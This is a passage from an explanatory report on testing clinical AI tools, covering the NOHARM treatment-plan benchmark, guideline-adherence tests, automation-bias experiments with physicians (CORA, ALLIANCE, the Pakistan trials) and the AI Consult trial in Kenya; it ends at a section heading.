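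The researchers planned to assess doctors' diagnostic reasoning, management decisions, speed and confidence. These outcomes reflect what doctors do with the answers, which neither of the larger comparisons measured. With about 20 doctors per tool, the trial would need a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations in the doctors' average scores to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is a large difference for two tools that both give mostly sensible answers. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind the models in the 2026 comparisons. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether either tool is better than none.

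## NOHARM: grading treatment plans by the harm they could cause

The NOHARM benchmark, unlike an exam, scores whole treatment plans and penalises a missing action according to the harm that omitting it could cause. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested 31 language models on the first version. A substantially revised version followed in July 2026.

### Real requests for advice

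At Stanford Health Care, a primary-care doctor can send a specialist a written question about a patient, and the specialist replies after reading the patient's record. Wu and colleagues started with 16,399 of these exchanges and kept the 4,356 that were recent and had a reply. Three physicians chose 149 that were detailed and clinically important. Specialists then reviewed them, and one specialist's objection was enough to exclude a case. The benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties.

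In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. Her next dose is due in two weeks, and she wants to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction. The researchers give the second plan as an example of a weaker response, though both read like competent advice.

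The revised benchmark adds ten altered versions of each case to check whether a system's advice holds up when a doctor presents the same problem differently. This makes 1,100 cases, but a system that fails one version will often fail the others. The intraclass correlation within a case was 0.5 to 0.85. The formula used for the asthma and angina trial gives a design effect of 6 to 9.5, so the 1,100 cases provide about as much information as 116 to 183 independent ones.

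### How experts rated each action

The researchers asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on every case, which produced 17,278 suggestions. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug at a stated dose. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists in most cases, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A high rating meant the benefits outweighed the harms and omitting the action could hurt the patient. A low rating meant taking the action could hurt the patient, and a middle rating meant the balance was uncertain. The scale also distinguished mild, moderate and severe harm.

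For a simple urinary infection, for example, a urine test and a standard antibiotic are appropriate, while opioids and a trip to the emergency department are not.

Asking language models for suggestions is a quick way to collect plausible mistakes. But if none of the eight models suggested a necessary action, it might not be on the list, and a plan that left it out would not be marked down.

### How a plan is scored

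A system writes its plan as free text. Several language models then check which of the listed actions the plan contains, according to the *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* from ARISE, the research network that runs the benchmark. A full run costs roughly $125 to $400 for a large model.

The main score in the revised version combines two measures. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes, and precision is the share of its recommendations that are appropriate. Both are weighted by harm, with 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. The score, called F1, is low if either measure is low:

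F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two plans for the 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation might each include four of the five appropriate actions and nothing else. The harm ratings in this example are invented.

| Appropriate action | Harm if left out | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily | Severe | 24 | Included | Missing |
| Check her blood count | Moderate | 8 | Included | Included |
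| Tell her to stop taking ibuprofen | Moderate | 8 | Included | Included |
| Book a follow-up visit | Mild | 1 | Included | Included |
| Give her a leaflet about her condition | Mild | 1 | Missing | Included |

An unweighted count gives both plans 80%. With weights, Plan A has a recall of 41/42, or 97.6%, and Plan B only 18/42, or 42.9%. Precision is 100% for both, so their F1 scores are 98.8% and 60.0%. Plan B would also count as a case with potential for severe harm, because it leaves her without protection against a stroke.

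The scoring is less reliable for wrong doses. A plan with the right drug at a different dose gets half credit, so proposing 5 mg of apixaban would earn 12 of the 24 points. The plan would lose more points if 5 mg were listed as a harmful action, but that depends on whether anyone anticipated that mistake when drawing up the list.

### Most severe errors are missing actions

The revised version tested 20 language models and four retrieval-based tools. In a summary of the results, *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and that missing actions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The retrieval tool LiSA had the lowest rate, 2.9%, according to *Independent benchmark* (2026) by AMBOSS, which makes LiSA. A plan that did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

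In the first version, 76.6% of the models' severe errors were failures to recommend a needed action. For a program that chose actions at random, the share was 63.9%, presumably because the lists of actions contained more vital steps than dangerous ones. The lists therefore explain part of the models' share, but the models still omitted more than chance would predict. A test that checks only for false statements would miss most of these errors.

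In the first version, Wu and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's score on the MedQA exam and either its safety score or the completeness of its plans. OpenEvidence later reported a score of 100% on MedQA.

### Rival claims about the retrieval tools

The four retrieval tools (LiSA, Doximity Ask, Glass Health and OpenEvidence) did better as a group than the leading general-purpose models, the opposite of the *Nature Medicine* result. They also held up better when a case was altered. But the general-purpose models needed a prompt asking for a complete plan to do their best and the clinical tools did not, so some of the clinical tools' advantage may come from built-in instructions to be thorough. As in the earlier comparisons, the tools may also use different underlying models, so the result does not isolate the effect of retrieval.

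AMBOSS advertised that LiSA ranked first, with an F1 score of 86.15%. Doximity also advertised its result. Writing on its behalf in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, Mullie (2026) reported that its tool had beaten OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The study found no statistically significant difference among the four retrieval tools, so a hospital should not choose between them by rank. Because the study had the equivalent of 116 to 183 independent cases, even LiSA's rate of 2.9% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

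One company asked for a repeat test because its system was being updated during the first, and the researchers published both results. Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* that Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, objected that a rigorous study would not let an AI "with perfect memories" ask for a second test. Publishing both results is a reasonable answer, although a system that has seen the cases once could in principle do better the second time.

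A related problem is that 30% of the cases have been public since June 2026. To see how access to the answers would affect results, Wu and colleagues gave one model the public answers and trained another on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the systems evaluated in the study showed this pattern.

The newest published score is higher still, at 88.6%. Medscape announced it for its Clarus model on 29 November 2026, when the best competitor had 86.2%. With so few independent cases, the 2.4-point lead may well be due to chance. A hospital comparing scores from after June should ask for the result on the private cases alone.

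### How doctors compare

For the first version, ten internal medicine physicians worked through 30 of the cases with the internet and reference works but no AI. On safety, they scored 9.7 percentage points below the best model and 19.2 points above the weakest models. The average model produced more complete plans than the physicians.

The revised study included a randomised experiment with 101 physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The same judges scored these plans, and those written with AI scored higher on average. The physicians often left out appropriate actions that the AI had suggested, but they also contributed actions that it had missed. If they had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than the AI alone.

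The physicians were volunteers recruited through social media and hospital mailing lists, and 82 of the 101 already used AI at least sometimes. Other physicians might gain less from the advice or trust it too readily.

### Objections to the scoring

The NOHARM raters disagreed about harm far less often than MYCIN's judges disagreed about treatment. For actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. A single action is easier to judge than a whole plan, and the specialists had already excluded any case that one of them objected to. The benchmark is therefore probably missing the most disputed cases, which may be the ones doctors most need help with.

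To limit the effect of the remaining disagreement, Wu and colleagues gave uncertain actions a third of the usual weight and counted a harm as severe only if all the raters did. The published rates of severe harm may be too low because of this second rule. If each of three raters independently recognised a truly severe harm 90% of the time, all three would do so only 73% of the time (0.9³), and the other 27% would count as moderate or less.

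The weights are also debatable. The researchers chose 1, 8 and 24 because small changes to these numbers barely altered the ranking of the models. This is a good reason to trust the ranking, but it isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

Another objection is that a benchmark has no clinician to catch errors. The scoring does not account for this, and the researchers warn against reading their harm rates as rates of harm in real care. A doctor would probably notice that a plan for atrial fibrillation contained no anticoagulant, but might not notice a missing blood test. In the randomised experiment, a doctor did consider the advice before deciding on the plan, but the cases were still written descriptions and no patient received the treatment.

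The scoring deals better with the risk that a system could avoid harmful recommendations by recommending very little. Every necessary action it omits lowers its recall, and doing nothing was worse than using any system tested. The SmartGuideline report, by contrast, counted a non-response as almost harmless. In the first version of NOHARM, a cautious model of this kind, o3 mini, scored highest for avoiding uncertain actions but included all the most important actions in only 28.2% of cases. Encouraging GPT-5, which was also cautious, to recommend more made its plans safer. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe, because it already recommended freely.

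A system might instead recommend as many actions as possible. Harmful and uncertain recommendations lower its precision; adding a penalty for long answers hardly changed the ranking. But the raters considered only medical harm to the patient, so the benchmark does not measure the cost of unnecessary tests.

The scoring also treats most actions as independent, though it makes some allowance for alternatives, such as two equally good antibiotics. So it would probably miss much of what was wrong with the plan for the hypothetical 79-year-old with five diseases.

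*No-Harm-Jury* proposes using a panel of language models instead of physicians to assess harm. The lower cost might allow more cases to be graded, but the panel could overlook the same necessary actions as the system it is grading.

### Patient facts that the search never finds

Systems tested on NOHARM work from written cases and cannot look anything up in the patient's record. Partly for that reason, the researchers edited the recommendations or added missing details in 61% of the cases. A treatment planner would have to find those details itself.

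Roberts and colleagues argue that this search will become the main source of error in clinical AI. An important fact can be missing from the output because the search did not return it, or because the language model received it and left it out. A better language model can help only in the second case. They expect language models to improve faster than search. To show how slowly search has advanced, they note that a basic system from the 1960s won the first round of a 2020 contest in searching COVID-19 research.

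Their article presents an argument rather than an experiment, and they know of no large study of how often such failures occur. Such a study is difficult partly because nobody can label every passage in thousands of long records. The standard method is to run several different search systems, pool their top results and have people judge only those. If the pool contains 40 relevant passages and the planner found 36, its recall appears to be 90%. But if the record contains another 20 that no system found, the true recall is 36 out of 60, or 60%.

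Testers can get a more accurate result by listing the facts a good answer needs and checking for each one. For the apixaban dose, the list would include age, weight, creatinine and interacting drugs. This is practical for a narrow decision but much harder for an open question about a patient with 20 years of notes.

Clinicians may not be looking for omissions. In interviews for a separate study, all eight clinicians raised hallucinations as a concern, but none had seriously considered missing facts until the interviewer brought them up. This is a small sample, but most published tests also focus more on hallucinations than on omissions. As Roberts and colleagues accept, models that can read more text at once will help, but patients' records are growing too.

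### More accurate answers with more dangerous errors

Retrieving relevant text may not make a model's answers safer. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions in radiology. A radiologist had labelled which wrong options could lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement, and the researchers call these high-risk errors. They also measured dangerous overconfidence, where a model chose a risky wrong answer and kept choosing it when they repeated the question.

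| What the model had besides the question | Correct | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Results of a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Explanation written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

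The multi-step search gave more correct answers than the single search but also slightly more high-risk errors. The share of wrong answers that were high-risk rose from 40% to 47%, and dangerous overconfidence returned to the level measured without any search. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen the multi-step search as an improvement.

The study's title somewhat overstates how much accuracy and safety diverge. They improved together in most of these comparisons, and the increase in high-risk errors between the two searches was one or two questions out of 200. The clinician's explanation is also an unrealistic standard, because the clinician knew the correct answer. Still, its large effect suggests that many of the errors came from the evidence the models had. Filling each model's context with as much retrieved text as it could hold raised accuracy only to 74.0% and made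 answers take 50% longer.

The dangerous errors were also concentrated on certain questions. On the 15 worst, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models made a high-risk error when they had no outside evidence. A majority vote among several models helps little when most of them make the same mistake, and the researchers' groups of three models did no better than their best member. In NOHARM, having a different model revise a plan worked better than having a model revise its own. A reviewer can add an action missing from the plan, which a vote among existing answers cannot do.

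### Recognising a guideline and following it

A model may also identify the right guideline but fail to apply it. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations, and extracted 32,155 recommendations. For each one, a language model wrote a conversation in which the recommendation applied.

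Eight models then did two tasks without access to the guidelines. In one, they read a conversation that contained the recommendation and had to identify it and name the guideline. In the other, the researchers removed the recommended answer, and the models had to continue the conversation. Another language model judged whether they followed the recommendation.

| Model | Recognised the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
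|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

GPT-5 followed nearly three times as many recommendations as Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, although the two recognised almost the same share. They would have scored about the same on a test of guideline knowledge.

The gap between recognising and following recommendations is partly due to the tasks, because it is easier to spot advice already on the page than to produce it unprompted. A model may also have given sensible advice that differed from the one recommendation being tested, for example by following another country's guideline. Fifty-six clinicians checked the method and found more than 99% of the conversations suitable. Their agreement with the automated judge was good (Cohen's kappa 0.62 to 0.84), but individual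 answers could still be misgraded.

All eight models date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Retrieval should largely solve the problem of naming the guideline, since the system can cite the document it fetched. It may not close the rest of the gap, because Zeng and colleagues found a similar one even in models that had the text of the revised guidelines.

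## CORA, Prof. Valmed and erroneous advice: experiments on what physicians accept

Most of NOHARM's scores leave out the doctor, who may catch a plan's errors or accept them. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong automated advice, measure how often each happens. These experiments began well before language models.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of drugs included one that was clearly dangerous for them. In a third of the cases, the prescribing software warned about the dangerous drug. In another third, it gave no warnings, and the students knew that it was not checking. In the rest, it missed the dangerous drug and warned about a safe one.

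| Warnings | Students missed the dangerous drug | Students left out the safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Correct warnings helped a great deal, but students with wrong warnings did much worse than students with none. The researchers had told the students that the warnings were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. Every faulty case included a false warning and omitted a needed one, so some students may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the false warning.

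Experienced doctors are only somewhat harder to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Accepting wrong advice can lead to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs, including anticoagulants.

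### Trained doctors and planted errors

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output.

In this trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a random half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors. Three reviewers, who did not know which advice a physician had seen, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

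Physicians who received advice containing errors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for physicians who received the erroneous advice and 90.5% for the others.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups had sound advice on three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, where the share of correct first-choice diagnoses would have been about 62% instead of 90%.

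Automation bias may not explain all of that loss. Physicians who rejected a wrong recommendation still went without the help of a correct one, and the trial had no group working without AI to show how large that help was. It also had no untrained group to show how many errors the course may have prevented. The planted errors were far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate. Physicians who spot one may be more careful with the next case, but they would have little reason to become suspicious of a system that is wrong once in 50 cases.

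### How CORA looks for evidence

The recommendations in the Pakistan trial came without sources. A retrieval-based system shows the passages behind its answer, which should make a wrong answer easier to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), a system they built for questions about skin disease.

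CORA can search more than once for the same question:

1. A language model decides which parts of the library to search, and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
2. A vector search fetches the 50 closest passages.
3. The model judges whether these contain enough information to answer the question. If they do not, it states what is missing, rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in total.
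4. A re-ranking model picks the ten best passages from all the rounds.
5. A second language model answers from those ten passages alone and lists the ones it used.

In the third step, a planner for apixaban might detect that the patient's weight is missing and search again. But this works only if a language model identifies what is missing and the search then finds it.

CORA searched 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook for evidence on 4,855 exam questions, but rated what it found as sufficient for only 2,207 of them (45.5%). Chanda and colleagues used only those questions in their tests, so the results apply only to cases where the system has found evidence it classed as sufficient. A product could decline to answer the rest, but that would leave more than half of the exam questions unanswered.

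The researchers also ran five language models with and without the library, a comparison that the published tests of OpenEvidence lack. With the library, GPT-5 gained 0.3 percentage points on the exam questions, reaching 93.0%. Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model that a hospital can run on its own computers, gained 1.4 points.

For a second set of questions, drawn from case reports published after the models' training ended, CORA searched 7,936 older case reports. GPT-5 gained 3.4 points and Llama 4 Scout gained 10.9. These gains may be larger than those on the exam questions partly because some exam questions were in the models' training data, which made the library less useful. The new questions also required a written answer instead of a choice between options, so the two sets are hard to compare directly.

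### 46 physicians and 736 decisions

In the main study, 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 exam questions. Of these physicians, 43 had finished their specialist training. Llama 4 Scout generated CORA's answers.

Each physician first answered a question alone. The screen then showed CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. Physicians marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own first answer. The study invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

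| Physician's first answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

With CORA, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% (521 of 736) to 82.6% (608 of 736). They corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and only one of the 46 physicians did worse overall.

Some of this improvement could have come from thinking about the question twice. In the Leeds abdominal pain study, more than half the gain came from a structured form with no computer advice. But CORA's advice itself seems to have mattered, because all 110 corrections came in decisions where its answer was right. In the 44 decisions where CORA's answer and the physician's first answer were both wrong, no physician found the right answer. If a second look were enough, a few probably would have, although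 these questions were presumably harder and CORA's wrong answer may have kept physicians from finding the right one.

This does not show that CORA helped more than a textbook would have, because the physicians could not consult anything else and the study had no group that used ordinary reference works.

### Adoption and resistance

Average accuracy can rise even as physicians make more errors that they would not have made alone. Chanda and colleagues therefore calculated two rates, using a method from earlier research on how people rely on AI.

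In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physician switched to CORA's answer in 110 of them, so the rate of adopting correct advice was 64.3%.

When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the correct answer in 31 of 48 decisions, a resistance to wrong advice of 64.6%.

Both rates exclude decisions where the physician and CORA were both right or both wrong, because the physician could not have used CORA's advice to tell which answer was correct. A physician who always chose correctly between their own answer and CORA's would score 100% on both rates.

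The 48 decisions account for 17 of the 23 right answers that physicians gave up. In the other six cases, CORA agreed with the physician's right answer, but the physician changed it anyway. Chanda and colleagues do not explain these cases, which may have been slips.

The counts also show why accuracy is a poor measure of how well physicians use a system. CORA's own answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so if physicians had copied every answer, they would have beaten the 82.6% they actually scored. But their adoption rate would have been 100% and their resistance 0%, and they would have caught none of CORA's errors. If they had followed CORA only when it was right, they would have scored 94.0%.

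The effect on accuracy depends on the two rates and on how often the doctor and the system are right:

change in accuracy = (share of cases where only the system is right × adoption) − (share where only the doctor is right × (1 − resistance))

For CORA, this gives a gain of 12.6 percentage points (23.2% × 0.643 − 6.5% × 0.354). The six unexplained changes reduce the gain to the 11.8 points that the study found.

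Other doctors could become less accurate with the same adoption and resistance rates as CORA's users. Suppose specialists are right in 95% of cases and a system in 85%, and the two make unrelated errors. Only the system is right in 4.25% of cases, and only the specialist is right in 14.25%. At CORA's rates, the specialists' accuracy would fall by about 2.3 points. Specialists might well resist wrong advice more often than CORA's users did, but a hospital would have to measure that rather than assume that a tool which helped other doctors will help them.

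### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The most important result came when Chanda and colleagues divided the decisions by whether the physician had marked at least one cited passage as supporting CORA's answer.

| What the physician did | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
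| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always kept their right answer when CORA was wrong and no passage seemed to support its advice, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when a passage did seem to support the wrong advice.

A passage can establish a wrong answer only if its source is wrong or out of date. But a passage can cover the right disease and drug without containing the fact that decides the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing. Similarly, the citation in the apixaban plan with the missing weight could persuade a doctor to change a correct dose of 2.5 mg to 5 mg.

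It was still reasonable for physicians to give weight to the citations. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting passage, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. In every decision in the table, either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. In the 144 decisions where a passage seemed to support CORA's answer, CORA was right 121 times (84%), so switching was usually the better choice.

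Even when no passage seemed to support its answer, CORA was right in 50 of 75 cases. By being sceptical in those cases, the physicians kept 23 right answers but missed 33 chances to correct a wrong one. Teaching doctors to distrust citations in general would therefore probably make them less accurate, at least with a system that is right as often as CORA.

### Why the citation result is uncertain

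The 34.8% comes from 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. The interval for the other group is 79.2% to 100%. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true difference could be much smaller than 57 points.

A more serious problem is that the physicians themselves judged whether the passages were supportive, after seeing CORA's answer, instead of being randomly assigned supportive or unsupportive passages. Some may have marked the passages as unsupportive because they were sure of their own answer, while others who had doubts may have read the same passages more generously. The instructions asked physicians to judge the passages separately from the answer, but that is hard to do. Either way, the physician's confidence would explain both the rating and the final decision, and removing the citations might not change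 that decision.

Other studies make it more plausible that citations have an effect of their own. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers. The participants were not experts, though, and they reported their trust in the answers instead of making decisions with them. In another study, highlighting parts of a scan made radiologists quicker to accept both correct and incorrect AI diagnoses.

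To settle the question, researchers would have to vary the answer and the citations separately. They could give one group of physicians a wrong answer with a passage on the right subject, a second group the same answer with a passage that contradicts it, and a third group the answer alone. If physicians resisted the answer equally often in all three groups, the citations would not be the cause.

It is also hard to know whether busy doctors would do better or worse than the physicians in this study. CORA's users had to judge every passage before they could continue, and highlighting made the relevant sentences easy to find. Many doctors in a clinic would not open the citations. The study's physicians had also committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, whereas a doctor who asks OpenEvidence about an unfamiliar disease may have no answer of their own to defend. But a doctor in a clinic can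 check a second source, which the study did not allow, and may take more care with a real patient than with an exam question.

### Prof. Valmed against ordinary reference works

A 2026 trial called ALLIANCE tested Prof. Valmed, the retrieval-based system with a European certificate, and included the comparison that the CORA study lacked. Johannes Knitza of Philipps University Marburg and colleagues randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to work with or without the system. According to the university's registration of the trial, *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, the control group could use any resource except language models.

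MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the three cases, which came from published reports of patients with Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever. All three are uncommon. The patient with Cogan syndrome was a 61-year-old man with ringing in his ears, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes. The physicians, only about a quarter of whom were rheumatologists, listed up to three possible diagnoses for each case and estimated how likely each one was.

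Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the physicians' accuracy before and after they used their assigned resources.

| | Prof. Valmed | Ordinary resources |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First diagnosis correct, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| One of three diagnoses correct, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

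Physicians with Prof. Valmed improved by 11.1 percentage points, about as much as CORA's users did, but the control group improved by 11.7 points. If the trial had lacked a control group, like the CORA study, the whole gain would have appeared to come from the software.

The study was too small to rule out that Prof. Valmed is better than a search engine. The 82 physicians made 246 diagnoses, which gives a margin of error of about 12 points on the difference between the groups. The result is compatible with anything from Prof. Valmed being 10 points better to it being 14 points worse. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because each physician contributed three diagnoses. Prof. Valmed's 10-point lead when any of three diagnoses counted could be a real benefit or chance (P = 0.291). Three cases are also too few to show much about how the system would do on other diseases.

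The time saved is the clearest benefit. Physicians made about as many mistakes per case in both groups, and a doctor could spend the spare two minutes on the patient, so Yesil Science is too harsh in arguing that faster work with the same accuracy has only "accelerated the rate of confident mistakes". But the time saved would not be worth it if doctors would otherwise have used those two minutes to check the answer. The published figures do not show how the physicians used the time.

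### Confidence and over-reliance in ALLIANCE

Before they used Prof. Valmed, the physicians in that group were on average 39% confident in their first diagnoses, but only 22% of those diagnoses were right. Afterwards their confidence was 57% and their accuracy 33%, so the gap grew from 17 points to 24. The control group showed the same pattern, so overconfidence was not specific to AI. Looking something up in an ordinary reference work may have much the same effect.

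In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also reported substantial over-reliance on Prof. Valmed and little under-reliance. The average accuracies are consistent with this. Working alone, Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, the same as the physicians who used it, and included it among three suggestions 47.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for the physicians. The physicians added little to the software's accuracy, though they did not necessarily copy it, since they and the software could have been right about different patients.

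Over-reliance matters more here than it did with CORA. A physician who copied CORA would have been right on 87.5% of the exam questions, while one who copied Prof. Valmed on these cases would have been wrong two-thirds of the time. Kremer and colleagues had already found Prof. Valmed weak on rare rheumatic diseases. Users seem not to have noticed its weakness, since about two-thirds of them called the system trustworthy and more than 80% said they would use it again, though only 36% said it was easy to correct mistakes when using it.

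As with SmartGuideline, such ratings show only that doctors are willing to use the system. Here the doctors liked the system even though it had not made them measurably more accurate than the control group.

### How well citations work as a check

Developers often present citations as a safeguard, and the US exemption for advice that a clinician can review rests on a similar idea. The CORA results can be used to estimate how well doctors' review of the advice works when they carry it out.

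The physicians' ratings can be treated as a test for wrong answers in the decisions where either the physician or CORA was right but not both. CORA was wrong in 48 of these, and the physicians found no supporting passage in 25, so the check caught 52% of the wrong answers. They also found no supporting passage for 50 of the 171 right answers, a false alarm rate of 29%. The check is a weak safeguard because it missed almost half of the wrong answers, even with every passage on the screen and the key sentences highlighted.

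Once physicians had decided that nothing supported CORA's wrong answer, though, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Most of the failures came earlier, when they read a passage on the right subject and took it as proof. This suggests that a system should help doctors judge the passage. Chanda and colleagues propose that it could show whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, and warn the doctor when the search found little. They also suggest requiring a check before a doctor can change an answer. Their study already had a similar step, since physicians had to rate the passages first, but 15 decisions still went from right to wrong after a passage had seemed supportive.

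A warning about the particular answer may work better than general advice to be careful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistan trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families.

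Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The effect could be small. Because these physicians saw both kinds of information, the trial cannot show which one helped.

The errors in this trial were also probably easier for other models to detect than real ones would be. The researchers had inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. When models make real errors, they often make the same ones, as Wind and colleagues found with radiology questions. If the models behind the traffic light made the same mistake as the one giving the advice, the light would be green, and a doctor who doubted the advice would have one more reason to accept it.

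## AI Consult in Kenya: a randomised trial with patient outcomes

The experiments with erroneous advice used written cases, but AI Consult is one of the few language-model systems that researchers have tested in a randomised trial with real patients. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built it for its clinical officers. These clinicians train for three years, spend a year as supervised interns, and then often treat patients with no senior colleague to consult.

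### How AI Consult works

AI Consult runs inside the patient record. Each time the clinical officer finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of drugs, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o without the patient's name. The officer then sees a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, or a red pop-up for serious ones. Officers can ignore the bell but must acknowledge the pop-up before continuing, and they don't have to follow the advice in either case.

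*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) gives the example of a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The officer prescribed rehydration salts and metronidazole, an antimicrobial drug. After a red alert showed that the child had no sign of an infection that metronidazole would treat, the officer removed the drug from the prescription.

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the 2024 version, in which officers had to press a button and choose one of four prompts. They used the tool in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt it to run automatically. Early tests of the new version produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made that threshold more lenient but kept the red alert for missing vital signs. A similar rule would help when an apixaban planner cannot find the patient's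 weight.

AI Consult does not appear to retrieve documents. Penda wrote summaries of Kenyan guidelines, such as how much fluid to give a dehydrated child, into the prompt, and neither Korom and colleagues nor the later trial paper describes a search step. The system therefore can't fetch the wrong guideline, but for anything outside the prompt it depends on what GPT-4o learned in training. Some officers asked for closer alignment with Kenyan guidelines, and one mentioned problems with meningitis and heart attacks, which retrieval might have helped to address.

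The trial therefore can't show how often a retrieval-based planner would miss a fact or cite a passage that doesn't support its claim. It is better evidence about what clinicians do with advice during real visits, and whether patients benefit. Even on those questions, AI Consult differs from a planner because it reviews decisions the officer has already made. Officers who have just explained a treatment to a patient have a reason to ignore the advice. A planner would instead give a busy doctor a finished plan, which the doctor has a reason to accept.

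### Fewer errors in 40,000 visits

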